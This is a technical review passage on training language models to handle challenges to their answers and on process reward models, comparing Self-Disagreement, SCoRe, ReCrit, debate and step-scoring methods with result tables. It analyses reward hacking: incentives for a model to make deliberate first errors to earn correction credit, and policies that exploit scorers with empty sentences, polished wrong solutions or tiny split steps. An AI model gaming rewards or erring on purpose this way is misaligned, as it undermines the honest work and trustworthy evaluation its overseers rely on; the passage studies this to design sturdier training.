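| Wrong | Right | Wrong (stubbornness) | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right (recovered) | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0.4 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2.4 | 2.0 |
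| Right | Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the pen example, suppose agent D answers 12 and the challenge argues for 15. D earns 2.4 by keeping 12 but only 0.5 by switching. If agent C answers 15 and the challenge points out the three pens given away, C earns 1.4 by switching and −0.5 by keeping 15. The correct choice earns 1.9 more in both cases, so after the first answer the reward favors neither holding nor yielding. If exactly one of the two answers is right, the model should switch whenever the challenge's answer is more likely to be right than its own.

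The ruling is about the challenge's answer, not its argument, so a model could get the 0.4 by solving the problem again and comparing the two answers, without weighing the argument.

### Can a deliberate first error pay?

The model can earn a reward of 2.4 by holding a right answer, or by correcting a wrong one after a challenge that is also wrong. In the notation used for correction bonuses, $a$ and $w$ are then both 1, which is the break-even point. A deliberate mistake can match an honest first answer but not beat it, and it earns only 1.4 if the challenge gives the right answer.

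The comparison changes if the model sometimes gives up right answers. Suppose that it accepts a wrong challenge to a right answer with probability $h$, and that it always recovers from a deliberate mistake. If the challenge to a wrong answer is right with probability $u$, starting right earns $2.4 - 1.9h$ on average and starting wrong earns $2.4 - u$. The mistake pays if

$$h > \frac{u}{1.9}$$

In training, the challenge had the right answer in 38% of the cases where the first answer was wrong. At that rate, a model that gives up more than 20% of its right answers when challenged could earn more reward by starting with a wrong one. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave up about 15% of its right answers in response to its own criticism, but Gemma-2 9B gave up at least 23%. Gemma may therefore have had an incentive to make mistakes early in training, although a model that gives in so easily is unlikely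 to recover every time. Training reduced Qwen's rate to below 2%, where starting with the right answer clearly earns more reward.

The tie at 2.4 matters because Self-Disagreement, unlike SCoRe, gives one reward for the whole exchange. The model therefore gets as much credit for correcting a wrong first answer as for holding a right one.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores a model on how it responds to a challenge. Correcting a wrong answer scores 1.0, keeping a right answer 0.6, staying wrong −0.1, and abandoning a right answer −1.0. Because a correction scores higher than keeping a right answer, applying this reward to the first answer would encourage the model to make deliberate mistakes and then correct them. *ReCrit* avoids this by updating the model only on its answer after the challenge.

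But ReCrit still compares responses with different first answers. If every response in a group ends right but half started wrong, the corrected answers get an advantage of +1 and the answers that were right throughout get −1, so training would discourage the model from holding right answers. Even so, ReCrit raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three science tests from 38.2% to 51.5% after a challenge. Part of this gain came from a separate model that tidied up the final answers.

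### More holding, less yielding

Abbasloo and Cheng tested their models on 327 questions kept out of training. A model answered each question once, and 17 challengers then argued against its answer: 15 other models, the untrained version of one of the two models in the study, and the model itself. This let the researchers compare how often the model kept a right answer when the challenge was wrong with how often it ended on the right answer when the challenge was correct.

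| Model | Held when it should | Yielded when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Untrained Gemma accepted nearly every challenge, so its 93.2% is weak evidence of good judgment. The trained models were much better at defending right answers, but they also rejected almost half of the correct challenges. After training, wrongly rejecting a challenge was a more common failure than wrongly accepting one, at least as a share of the cases where each could occur.

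Part of the fall in yielding comes from comparing different questions. A trained model answers more questions correctly, so its remaining wrong answers are probably on harder ones, where a correct challenge is also harder to recognise. Abbasloo and Cheng removed this difference by giving every model the untrained model's first answers and the challenges to them. The last column averages the two rates. A model that never changes its answer scores 50%, as does one that always adopts the challenger's.

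| Model and training | Held | Yielded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen, told firmly to keep its answer | 59.5% | 81.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen, accuracy only | 51.7% | 85.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen, SCoRe | 49.6% | 88.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen, Self-Disagreement with a stubbornness penalty of 2 | 84.1% | 64.8% | 74.5% |
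| Gemma, untrained | 24.8% | 93.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma, accuracy only | 22.3% | 94.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemma, SCoRe | 31.9% | 93.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemma, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |

The trained models got better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, and Gemma improved much more than Qwen. Qwen's average rose by only 5 points while its holding rate rose by 36, so most of the change in its behaviour was a general shift toward holding. Raising the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2 moved Qwen part of the way back toward yielding, which changed the mistake it made more often without clearly improving its average.

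Training may also discourage correct yielding because it scores the whole exchange together. Suppose half the responses in a group hold right answers and earn 2.4, while the other half yield correctly and earn 1.4. All make the right decision, but those that yield get an advantage of −1, so training makes both their wrong first answers and their correct rulings less likely. Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning avoids this problem because it compares each response only with others to the same pair. Abbasloo and Cheng did not test whether separate groups would preserve more yielding.

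Earlier attempts to reduce capitulation had similar losses. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found that training a model only to resist wrong persuasion destroyed its ability to accept correct persuasion, and that training it only to accept did the reverse, so they trained for both. When Abbasloo and Cheng tested the released model, its hold rate was 15.1 points higher than that of the Llama model it came from and its yield rate was 14.7 points lower, so the average of the two rates hardly changed. A Self-Disagreement version of the same Llama model averaged 5.7 points higher than the released model, although the two were trained on different data.

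Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, give a possible reason. They trained four small models to keep right answers when a user merely insisted on a wrong one, then checked whether the models still accepted real evidence. On a fact-checking test, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to insistence 33 points less often, but it also used correct evidence about 50 points less often. When they trained for both goals together, at least one still failed to improve in 7 of 16 combinations of model and test. Many of the same components inside the models drove both behaviours, so a change that weakens one can easily weaken the other.

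A model that resists false claims can still be poor at accepting corrections. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that read images and found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often but also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted considerably more corrections.

How much it matters that a trained model yields less depends on who is challenging it. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the challenger, untrained Gemma ended with 76.3% of its answers right and trained Gemma with 72.3%, so giving in was the better policy against an opponent that strong. Trained Gemma did better than untrained Gemma against the other challengers, and trained Qwen did better than untrained Qwen against every challenger.

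The test may also make holding an answer look more useful than it would be in an ordinary discussion. Its challengers were told to argue against every answer, including right ones, whereas a strong peer free to agree would usually object only when it had reached a different answer.

### Better decisions or easier situations?

A model can end up right more often because it decides better when challenged, or because it starts with more right answers. To separate these, Abbasloo and Cheng sorted every exchange by whether the first answer was right and whether the challenge was. If $\pi_m$ is the share of exchanges in situation $m$, and $r_m$ is how often the model then ends with the right answer, its final accuracy is the sum of $\pi_m r_m$. The change from training is

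$$\sum_m (\pi_m^{\text{new}} - \pi_m^{\text{old}})\,r_m^{\text{old}} + \sum_m \pi_m^{\text{new}}\,(r_m^{\text{new}} - r_m^{\text{old}})$$

The first sum is the gain from easier situations and the second the gain from better decisions, which they call skill.

| Training | Qwen, situations | Qwen, skill | Gemma, situations | Gemma, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +1.0 | −1.3 | +1.4 | −2.5 |
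| SCoRe | +0.9 | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Self-Disagreement | +1.3 | +11.1 | +0.5 | +14.8 |

On these figures, nearly all the gain from Self-Disagreement is skill, and the other methods produce no gain in skill. But a model could also raise its skill term without better judgment, simply by no longer changing its answers. This is because the model's first answer was right and the challenge wrong far more often than the reverse on this test (41% of exchanges compared with 13% for trained Qwen). Using the published rates, no longer changing answers would add about 8 points for Qwen and 6 for Gemma. Both trained models score higher than they would this way, but Qwen by only about 3 points.

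The split for Gemma also depends on how the formula weights the two parts. Training raised Gemma's share of right first answers from 40% to 58%. The extra right answers add little to the first sum because it uses the untrained model's rates, and that model gave up most of its right answers when wrongly challenged. If the first sum uses the trained model's rates instead, and the second uses the old mix of situations, Gemma gains about 12 points from situations and 3 from skill. For Qwen, the same switch leaves skill at about 9.5 points. The comparison with fixed first answers and challenges doesn't depend on this choice, so it is better evidence that Gemma's judgment improved.

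Results on nine public benchmarks make the practical effect clearer. Each model answered, criticised its own answer, and answered again.

| Model and training | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, accuracy only | 54.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen, SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen, Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemma, untrained | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemma, accuracy only | 37.0% | 23.1% |
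| Gemma, SCoRe | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma, Self-Disagreement | 36.9% | 37.8% |

Training for accuracy alone made Gemma's first answers as good as Self-Disagreement did, but accuracy fell by almost 14 points after the model responded to its own criticism. During one such run on Qwen, the share of right answers that the model gave up when challenged rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. Self-Disagreement stopped the criticism from doing harm but hardly made it useful, since the final answers were only 0.3 and 0.9 points more accurate than the first ones. When both the first answer and the challenge were wrong, the trained models found the right answer only about 4% of the time.

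Self-Disagreement had one advantage over the alternatives because its models trained with the instructions used in the test. SCoRe's models had practised revising after a fixed warning rather than an argument. When Abbasloo and Cheng removed the request for a ruling from the test instructions, the other Qwen models did worse, so that request was not what had held them back.

### What the ruling and the argument contribute

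Self-Disagreement rewards several things at once, so its overall success doesn't show whether rewarding a correct ruling helps. One version required the ruling but didn't reward it. Trained this way, Qwen capitulated to its own criticism on 2.9% of all questions, compared with 10.3% before training and 1.0% with the full reward. Most of the reduction therefore didn't depend on rewarding the ruling. With fixed challenges, this version held less often and yielded more often than the full version, and its average was 74.6%, slightly above the full version's 73.8%. Rewarding the ruling mainly moved the model further toward holding.

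Requiring a model to write a ruling may matter more than rewarding it for the ruling. In shorter runs on Qwen, Abbasloo and Cheng kept the exchange the same and changed only the ruling and the rewards.

| What training rewarded | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer only | 60.6% |
| First and final answers | 68.2% |
| Full reward, but no ruling | 59.9% |
| Full reward with ruling | 72.2% |

Rewarding the two answers produced about two thirds of the difference between the first and last rows. This version resembles Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, which also does well without rewarding the decision itself. Adding the penalties and the extra credit for recovery, but not asking for a ruling, removed the whole gain, and it is not clear why. Each result comes from one training run, so the exact differences may not replicate.

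To test whether the content of the challenges mattered, the researchers replaced every challenge with the same passage. It told the model that its solution was "not framed rigorously" and asked it to reconsider, but named no error and proposed no answer. Training with this passage raised Qwen's final accuracy on the nine benchmarks by 2.7 points, compared with 5.9 for real challenges. Challenges from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so a stronger opponent didn't increase the gain.

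The fixed passage never gives a right answer, so it removes both the argument and any chance for the model to err by stubbornly rejecting a challenge. The 2.7 points therefore come from training in which ignoring the challenge was always correct. The remaining 3.2 points could come from practice with real arguments, from practice at sometimes accepting a challenge, or from both.

An empty challenge can also help by making the model check its work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such challenges can help a model correct itself if it is allowed to reason before answering, and that the balance between correction and capitulation depends on how long the reply is allowed to be. But on short factual questions, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models abandon right answers without fixing wrong ones. Rechecking can fix a calculation but can't recover a forgotten fact,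 so results from one kind of question may not apply to the other.

### Checks for gaming, and what they miss

Abbasloo and Cheng track first-answer accuracy to detect deliberate mistakes. It rose under every method, including Self-Disagreement, so they treat it only as a safeguard.

A second check tested whether the model was just copying the challenger. When training rewarded only the first answer, the final answer matched the challenger's 69.3% of the time. This fell to between 39.3% and 41.9% when training rewarded correct rulings. In the version with no ruling, the rate was 70.5%, which suggests the ruling caused the change. Under 2% of answers were badly formatted in every Self-Disagreement run, so the model was not exploiting the program that reads them.

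A model that refused every challenge would pass all three checks, because it would keep its first-answer accuracy, copy less and format its answers correctly. Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge this, and rely on the stubbornness penalty and separate measurements of yielding to catch such a model. Those measurements show that the trained models reject almost half of the correct challenges.

They also asked the jury of three models to judge the reasoning without seeing the right answers. In each of 121 cases where an untrained model gave in, the jury judged that it had conceded or repeated the challenge without making a real argument. Among answers that the model held, the share that were poorly reasoned fell from 20.2% before training to 12.6% after it. But the jury read only the written text, and the researchers say that a high score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. A model could decide by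 checking which answer seems more likely and then write a convincing rebuttal.

The gains persisted through repeated challenges. After three rounds of self-criticism, trained Qwen was right on 72.0% of the test questions and trained Gemma on 52.4%, compared with at most 64.8% and 41.7% for other versions of those models. The training method also raised final accuracy for four other models by 2 to 15 points.

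All of this training used questions with a reference answer that a program could match exactly. The program needs that reference to grade the first answer, the final answer and the ruling. Many disagreements between agents, such as those over how to interpret a document or whether an experiment supports a conclusion, have no such answer. Training on those would need a judge, which would bring back the risk that the model learns to exploit the judge.

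## Scoring the written reasoning step by step

Self-Disagreement rewards a correct ruling but does not score the argument itself. Researchers usually score the text with a process reward model, which is trained to give each step of a solution a score, typically between 0 and 1. They have mostly tested these models on a single agent solving mathematics problems, not on discussions.

### How a scorer learns to grade steps

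A process reward model learns from solutions whose steps are labeled. In early work from 2022 and 2023, people marked each step as right or wrong. This is slow and expensive, so later projects estimated the labels automatically from final answers. A program cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. The step's label is the fraction of those attempts that reach the correct answer. In the pen example, suppose that seven of eight continuations of "3 × 5 = 15" end in 12, but only one of eight continuations of "3 × 5 = 16" does. The first step gets a label of 0.875 and the second gets 0.125.

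A person's label for a reasoning step can disagree with an estimate of how often solutions continued from that step succeed, because the estimate depends only on final answers. For example, if assuming that a triangle is equilateral usually gives the right maximum area, the step gets a high estimate, even though a person could mark the unproved assumption as invalid. The estimate also depends on which model finishes the solutions, since a strong model may correct an error such as 3 × 5 = 16 and still reach the right answer.

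Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie the step scores to the final answer explicitly. Their scorer estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the one that puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that a solution with $T$ steps stays on course throughout is

$$S_T = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

The reward for step $t$ is $\log(1-h_t)$, so the rewards for all the steps add up to $\log S_T$. If the three steps of a solution have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, then $S_T$ is 0.36 and the rewards are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22. This is potential-based reward shaping, with $\log S_t$ as the potential.

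Zhang and colleagues train the scorer to raise its estimate of $S_T$ for solutions with right answers and lower it for the others. For wrong solutions, they also train it to locate the first error. But every solution with a right answer counts as having stayed on course, so the scorer would learn to give high scores to the two cancelling errors in the pen example. It may predict right answers well and still miss the lucky solutions that a process reward is supposed to catch.

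### From step scores to a single reward

Many training methods need one number for the whole solution. Suppose that three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Rule | Combined score | How a policy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.80 | End convincingly, whatever came before |
| Minimum | 0.20 | Make few claims that could be wrong |
| Average | 0.63 | Add easy steps to dilute the bad one |
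| Product | 0.14 | Make few claims that could be wrong |

Using the last step's score makes sense if the scorer estimates the chance of success, since its final estimate should reflect all the earlier steps. The minimum suits a scorer trained to find errors, because one false step can invalidate a proof. With the average, adding seven easy steps that each score 0.9 to a three-step solution would raise its score from 0.63 to 0.82 without fixing any of the original steps. With the minimum or the product, an extra step can never raise the score, so a policy scores best by writing very little.

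### Letting a debate label the steps

Labels can also come from a debate. In *Debate4MATH*, Zhang and Xiong (2025) had agents debate how much each step contributed to a solution, then labelled the step based on the winner's position and the judge's confidence. They produced 46,000 labelled steps, trained a reward model on them, and used its scores to train a mathematics model by reinforcement learning. That model solved 83.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 45.1% of the harder MATH set. Zhang and Xiong report that this was 1.2% and 3.5% better than the best earlier methods.

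A debate might expose an error that a single reader would miss, but the debaters only take part in the labelling. The policy then trains against a fixed scorer, with no opponent to point out new ways the policy is exploiting it. The labels also depend on the judge. If a debater convinces the judge that a false step is correct, the reward model learns to give high scores to similar steps, and the accuracy figures don't show how often this happened.

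### Confidence, relevance and coherence

Splitting text into steps is easy for arithmetic but harder for an argument about a document. In *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) avoid splitting it by scoring the reasoning as a whole on three dimensions, none of which requires the correct answer.

The confidence score uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. It is the average log-probability over the reasoning plus the total log-probability of the answer. The relevance score comes from a ranking model, which rates how well the reasoning fits the question and any supporting documents, and whether the answer follows from it. For coherence, a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model rates the logic and general quality of the text. Wang and colleagues put the three scores on a common scale within each group of responses and combine them as

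$$R = 0.1\,\text{confidence} + 0.2\,\text{relevance} + 0.7\,\text{coherence}$$

They chose the weights by trying different combinations on a validation set. Nearly all of the benefit came from coherence. When they used the scores to pick one of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to each question, the combined score picked a right answer 78.57% of the time, coherence alone 78.55%, and random choice 67.17%. Confidence, a measure of the model's certainty about its own words, did slightly worse than random when used alone, at 65.44%.

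Wang and colleagues then had models write 20 responses to each question and trained them to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one, whether or not either was right. For comparison, they trained the same models to prefer a random right answer to a random wrong one. With Llama, training on the quality scores gave better results on all 19 tests. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 39.6% to 48.4% with the quality scores and to 43.4% with right and wrong answers.

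The scores were useful even when both responses in every pair were wrong. Llama still reached 48.4% on MATH500 after learning to prefer the higher-scoring wrong answer, and it did better on 18 of the 19 tests than it did after training on random pairs of wrong answers. A model can learn from a wrong solution because the solution can contain a good method and one slip.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for right answers with flawed reasoning, and it found far fewer in the training examples that their scores had selected. This result is evidence only about the examples, not about what the models wrote after training. The responses also came from a fixed collection, so the model could not try new ways to raise its score, as it can at every update in reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues used the quality score as the only reward in GRPO, Llama's accuracy on MATH500 was 38.0%,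 slightly below its starting accuracy.

### What a policy learns from the scorer

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy can search for a scorer's weaknesses. They first edited existing solutions and measured the average change in the scores given by two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, one from the Qwen family and one from Skywork.

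| Edit | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Insert an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing had no meaningful effect on either model's scores, as it should. But an unsupported assumption barely changed the Skywork model's score, and the Qwen model gave a solution almost the same score when the problem was left out of its input. Token strings optimised to raise the score also produced undeservedly high scores from a smaller Skywork model.

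Next, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a scorer's output as the reward. In one run, the reward was the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer's score at the last step of each solution. It rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, and accuracy never exceeded 3–4%.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward was the minimum score over all reasoning steps. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy always wrote the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so any attempt at the mathematics could only have lowered the minimum.

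To find out what the Skywork scorer had been rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The other 57% survived rephrasing but may not reflect better reasoning, because the policy still got almost every training problem wrong. It could include the effect of an impressive-looking structure or a plausible but false argument. The 43% is therefore better read as a minimum for how much of the gain did not come from better reasoning.

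This was a severe test because the policy was small and the problems were far too hard for it. It had few right solutions to learn from and could gain a lot of reward from wrong ones that looked convincing. The training runs used only two scorers, and the rephrasing result applies to one of them. A stronger policy on easier problems might improve for a while before it learns the same tricks.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure with a larger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and scorers they had trained themselves. With two standard types of process reward model, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy's answers became long and extremely repetitive. The earlier exploit was a single empty sentence, which suggests that a length penalty alone wouldn't be a general solution.

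Their own scorer, which ties each step to the final answer, didn't show this pattern. It had no access to correct answers during the policy's training, yet it produced higher accuracy than an ordinary final-answer reward on all six mathematics tests. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, 43.3% against 30.0%, but that is only four of the test's 30 problems. On MATH500, accuracy was 77.8% against 76.2%. A better scorer clearly helps, but every step's reward is zero or negative, so a policy could still gain by making no claims, as in the empty opening sentence, if the scorer didn't penalize that.

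### Adding quality to correctness, or multiplying by it

Where the correct answers are available, a designer can combine them with the quality score. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the quality score, from 0 to 1. The simplest reward adds them:

$$R = c + kq$$

The constant $k$ sets how much quality counts. If $k$ is below 1, a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one, however badly it is written. Gating pays for quality only when the answer is right:

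$$R = c\,(1 + kq)$$

A small $k$ looks like a safe way to add quality, but GRPO can magnify it, as it can a small correction bonus. Suppose all four agents in the pen example answer 15. One writes a polished explanation that scores 0.8, and the others score 0.4. Every $c$ is zero, so with the additive reward each agent earns $kq_i$. If the quality scores have mean $\bar q$ and standard deviation $s_q$, then the advantage is

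$$A_i = \frac{kq_i - k\bar q}{k s_q} = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{s_q}$$

The constant $k$ cancels, so the polished wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73 whether $k$ is 0.5 or 0.001, the same as if it were the only right answer in the group. With gating, all four answers get zero reward and the policy learns nothing from the question.

The table gives the advantages for the same quality scores when different agents are right, with $k = 0.5$.

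| Right answers | Polished, additive | Others, additive | Polished, gated | Others, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | −0.58 each | 0 | 0 |
| One of the plain ones | −0.24 | +1.70 (right), −0.73 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1.73 (right), −0.58 (wrong) |
| All | +1.73 | −0.58 each | +1.73 | −0.58 each |

The first row matters most on hard questions. If a policy is right on 3% of attempts, a group of 16 responses contains no right answer about 61% of the time. With an additive reward, most of its training would come from comparing wrong answers with one another. In a discussion, this could do further damage because the other agents read the polished wrong answer. GRPO variants that don't divide by the standard deviation reduce the problem. In the first row, they would give advantages of +0.15 and −0.05, and a smaller $k$ would shrink them further.

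The last row shows a limit of gating. When every answer is right, the two rewards are identical and the quality score alone determines which responses become more likely, so a policy could still learn empty stylistic tricks. Gating stops polish from compensating for a wrong answer, but it doesn't make $q$ a better measure of reasoning. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck can still receive the full bonus if its prose is confident.

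### Evidence for and against gating

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, compared the two approaches in a model that answers questions about images. Their reward has three main parts. The first is for a right answer, the second is for correctly deciding whether the question needs written reasoning, and the third is for the quality of that reasoning. To score quality, the model Gemini answers yes or no to whether the reasoning is logically coherent, whether its facts match the image and the question, and whether it justifies the answer. The quality score is the average of these three verdicts.

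They either multiplied the three parts or averaged them. The last column comes from a separate comparison in which they rewarded only the answer.

| Test | Multiplied | Averaged | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 49.4 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| LogicVista | 63.8 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| MMMU | 66.1 | 63.8 | – |

Multiplying the answer score by the reasoning score worked better than averaging them on all three tests. On the two tests that also included a version that ignored the reasoning, averaging did worse than that version. The product is stricter than $c(1+kq)$ because it gives no credit for a right answer when the reasoning is completely unsound.

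The average was also a weak baseline. It weights its three parts equally, so a wrong answer with well-rated reasoning and a correct decision about when to reason scores 2/3, while a right answer with neither scores 1/3. The result shows that giving correctness so little weight is harmful, but not how a small quality bonus would have performed.

Shu and colleagues also found that yes-or-no verdicts from the judge worked better than scores on a continuous scale, by 2.1 to 4.4 points. They suggest that a judge can't reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8. With GRPO, this noise in the scores can matter a great deal when the answers are equally correct.

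When the reasoning was also rewarded, the judge rated it as increasingly consistent with the model's answers during training. When only the final answer was rewarded, consistency fell late in training. This supports the worry that final-answer rewards let a model's reasoning become inconsistent with its answers. However, the first model was trained on this kind of rating, so its high ratings are weaker evidence that its reasoning improved. A rating of the text also can't establish whether the steps that look sound caused the answer.

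The strongest evidence against gating comes from Wang and colleagues, who calculated one GRPO advantage from correctness and another from their quality score, then added the two. In principle this is riskier than adding the rewards, because normalising the quality scores separately gives them full weight in every group. Suppose two of four answers are right, and the only polished answer is wrong. The polished answer has a correctness advantage of −1 and a quality advantage of +1.73, for a total of +0.73, while a plain right answer gets only 1 − 0.58 = +0.42.

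Yet the combination beat the final-answer reward in 22 of 24 comparisons across three models and eight tests, tied in one and lost in one by 0.1 points. On MATH500, Llama scored 45.4% with the combination and 40.8% with the final-answer reward. Zhang and colleagues also got better results on all six of their tests by combining their step rewards with a final-answer reward than by using the final-answer reward alone.

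These results conflict less than they seem to. Quality scores for wrong answers help when they reflect real progress and hurt when they reflect polished writing. Wang and colleagues had favourable conditions because their scorer had 70 billion parameters and the policies it scored had about 8 billion. Gating protects against the harmful scores but also discards the useful ones, so it makes most sense when the scorer is weak compared with the policy or when training runs long enough for the policy to find the scorer's faults.

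### Rewarding only the steps before the first error

A scorer can also give some credit to wrong solutions without rewarding the mistakes in them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the scores only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Of the 3,000 wrong solutions they examined, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps.

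They also tested whether these openings were worth keeping. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but found the right answer at least once when it continued from one of its own correct openings. Part of the improvement comes from extra attempts, because the model continued each opening 32 times.

The method gives every token of a correct solution a value of 1. In a wrong solution, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The program averages these values over each response, takes the mean of the averages across the group, and subtracts that mean from each token's value. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

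Suppose four wrong solutions each have ten equally long steps, with four, two, two and no correct steps before the first error. Their average rewards are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.1. Tokens before the first error get an advantage of +0.4, and all other tokens get −0.1. A polished solution that goes wrong in its first step therefore gets a negative advantage on every token, whereas the additive reward might have given it the highest advantage in the group.

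To find the errors, Liu and colleagues used the same Qwen scorer that had rewarded Tiwari and colleagues' policy for its empty sentence. They treated the first step that scored below 0.8 as the first error, and chose that threshold using solutions in which people had marked the mistakes. They compared their method with ordinary GRPO and with a weighted sum of correctness and the average step score. The figures are average accuracy over eight mathematics tests.

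| Model | Final answer only | Step scores added | First error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Compared with ignoring the step scores, adding them to the reward made all three models worse, while using them only to locate errors made all three better. Apparently, a scorer can be good enough to find mistakes even when training a model to maximise its scores works poorly. The threshold also limits how much a policy can gain from style, because raising a step's score from 0.85 to 0.99 has no effect.

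The policy still learned to exploit the reward by splitting its work into many tiny steps, which the program recognised by labels such as "Step 1". If a long step contained an error near the end, splitting it moved most of its text into the rewarded opening. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by withholding the reward from the last part of the opening, a stretch as long as the question, but they acknowledge that this does not fully solve it.

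Their method also applies the scorer only to solutions with wrong answers. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck still gets full credit for every token, so the method improves learning from failed solutions but does not fix the original problem with final-answer rewards.

### When no process reward helped

Process rewards can also fail without obvious hacking. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) gave three Qwen models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) problems that require long chains of deduction. In one set, the models had to work out the price of a dish from statements comparing it with other dishes. The researchers removed a necessary statement from half the problems, so the right answer to those was "Unknown".

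With a final-answer reward, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to everything, and so scored 50% without solving any answerable problem. One might expect a process reward to fix this extreme case of right answers without reasoning.

The researchers tried many designs. They split the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and rewarded the reasoning and the answer either separately or in a weighted combination. The scores came from a judge model, rules that checked intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs provided a useful learning signal for any of the three models, on either the price problems or a second set about logical implications. Even the designs that seemed plausible suited only one kind of problem.

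The researchers give no figures for these attempts, so we can't tell how close any came to working or how thoroughly each was tuned. The models were also small. But the failure of the rule-based checks is notable, because a program that compares intermediate prices with the correct ones is much harder to fool with good style than a learned scorer is.

Adding one complete, correct solution to every group of responses did help, because there was always something better to compare the failures with. On the price problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model then solved 99.3%, including nearly all the answerable ones. The other two reached only 65.7% and 60.6%. Training first on easier problems brought the 3-billion-parameter model to 94.1% but left the smallest at 50%. These models seem to have struggled mainly because they almost never produced a correct chain of reasoning, and a reward can only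 reinforce behaviour that sometimes occurs.

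## Using a critic and a judge to supply the reward

A trained step scorer stays fixed while the policy learns to exploit its weaknesses. Debate training adds an opponent that also learns. A solver answers a question, a critic attacks the answer, and a judge decides whether the solver wins. The solver receives reward $r$ and the critic receives $1-r$, so when the solver finds a trick that fools the judge, the critic can increase its own reward by learning to expose it. Self-Disagreement also shows a model arguments against its answer, but it doesn't train the model to write better counterarguments.

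### Why a lie might be easier to expose than to defend

Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hope that if this is true, training will reach an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither can win more often by changing only its own strategy.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge can add and can test a single number, but can't count all the primes, so Alice must say how many there are in each half. The true counts are four from 1 to 8 and two from 9 to 16, so if her two counts add up to seven, at least one is false. Her opponent, Bob, picks a false one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After four splits she is making a false claim about a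 single number, perhaps that 15 is prime, and the judge can check it. Numbers up to a million take only 20 splits. If Bob plays well, Alice can win only by giving the right total at the start.

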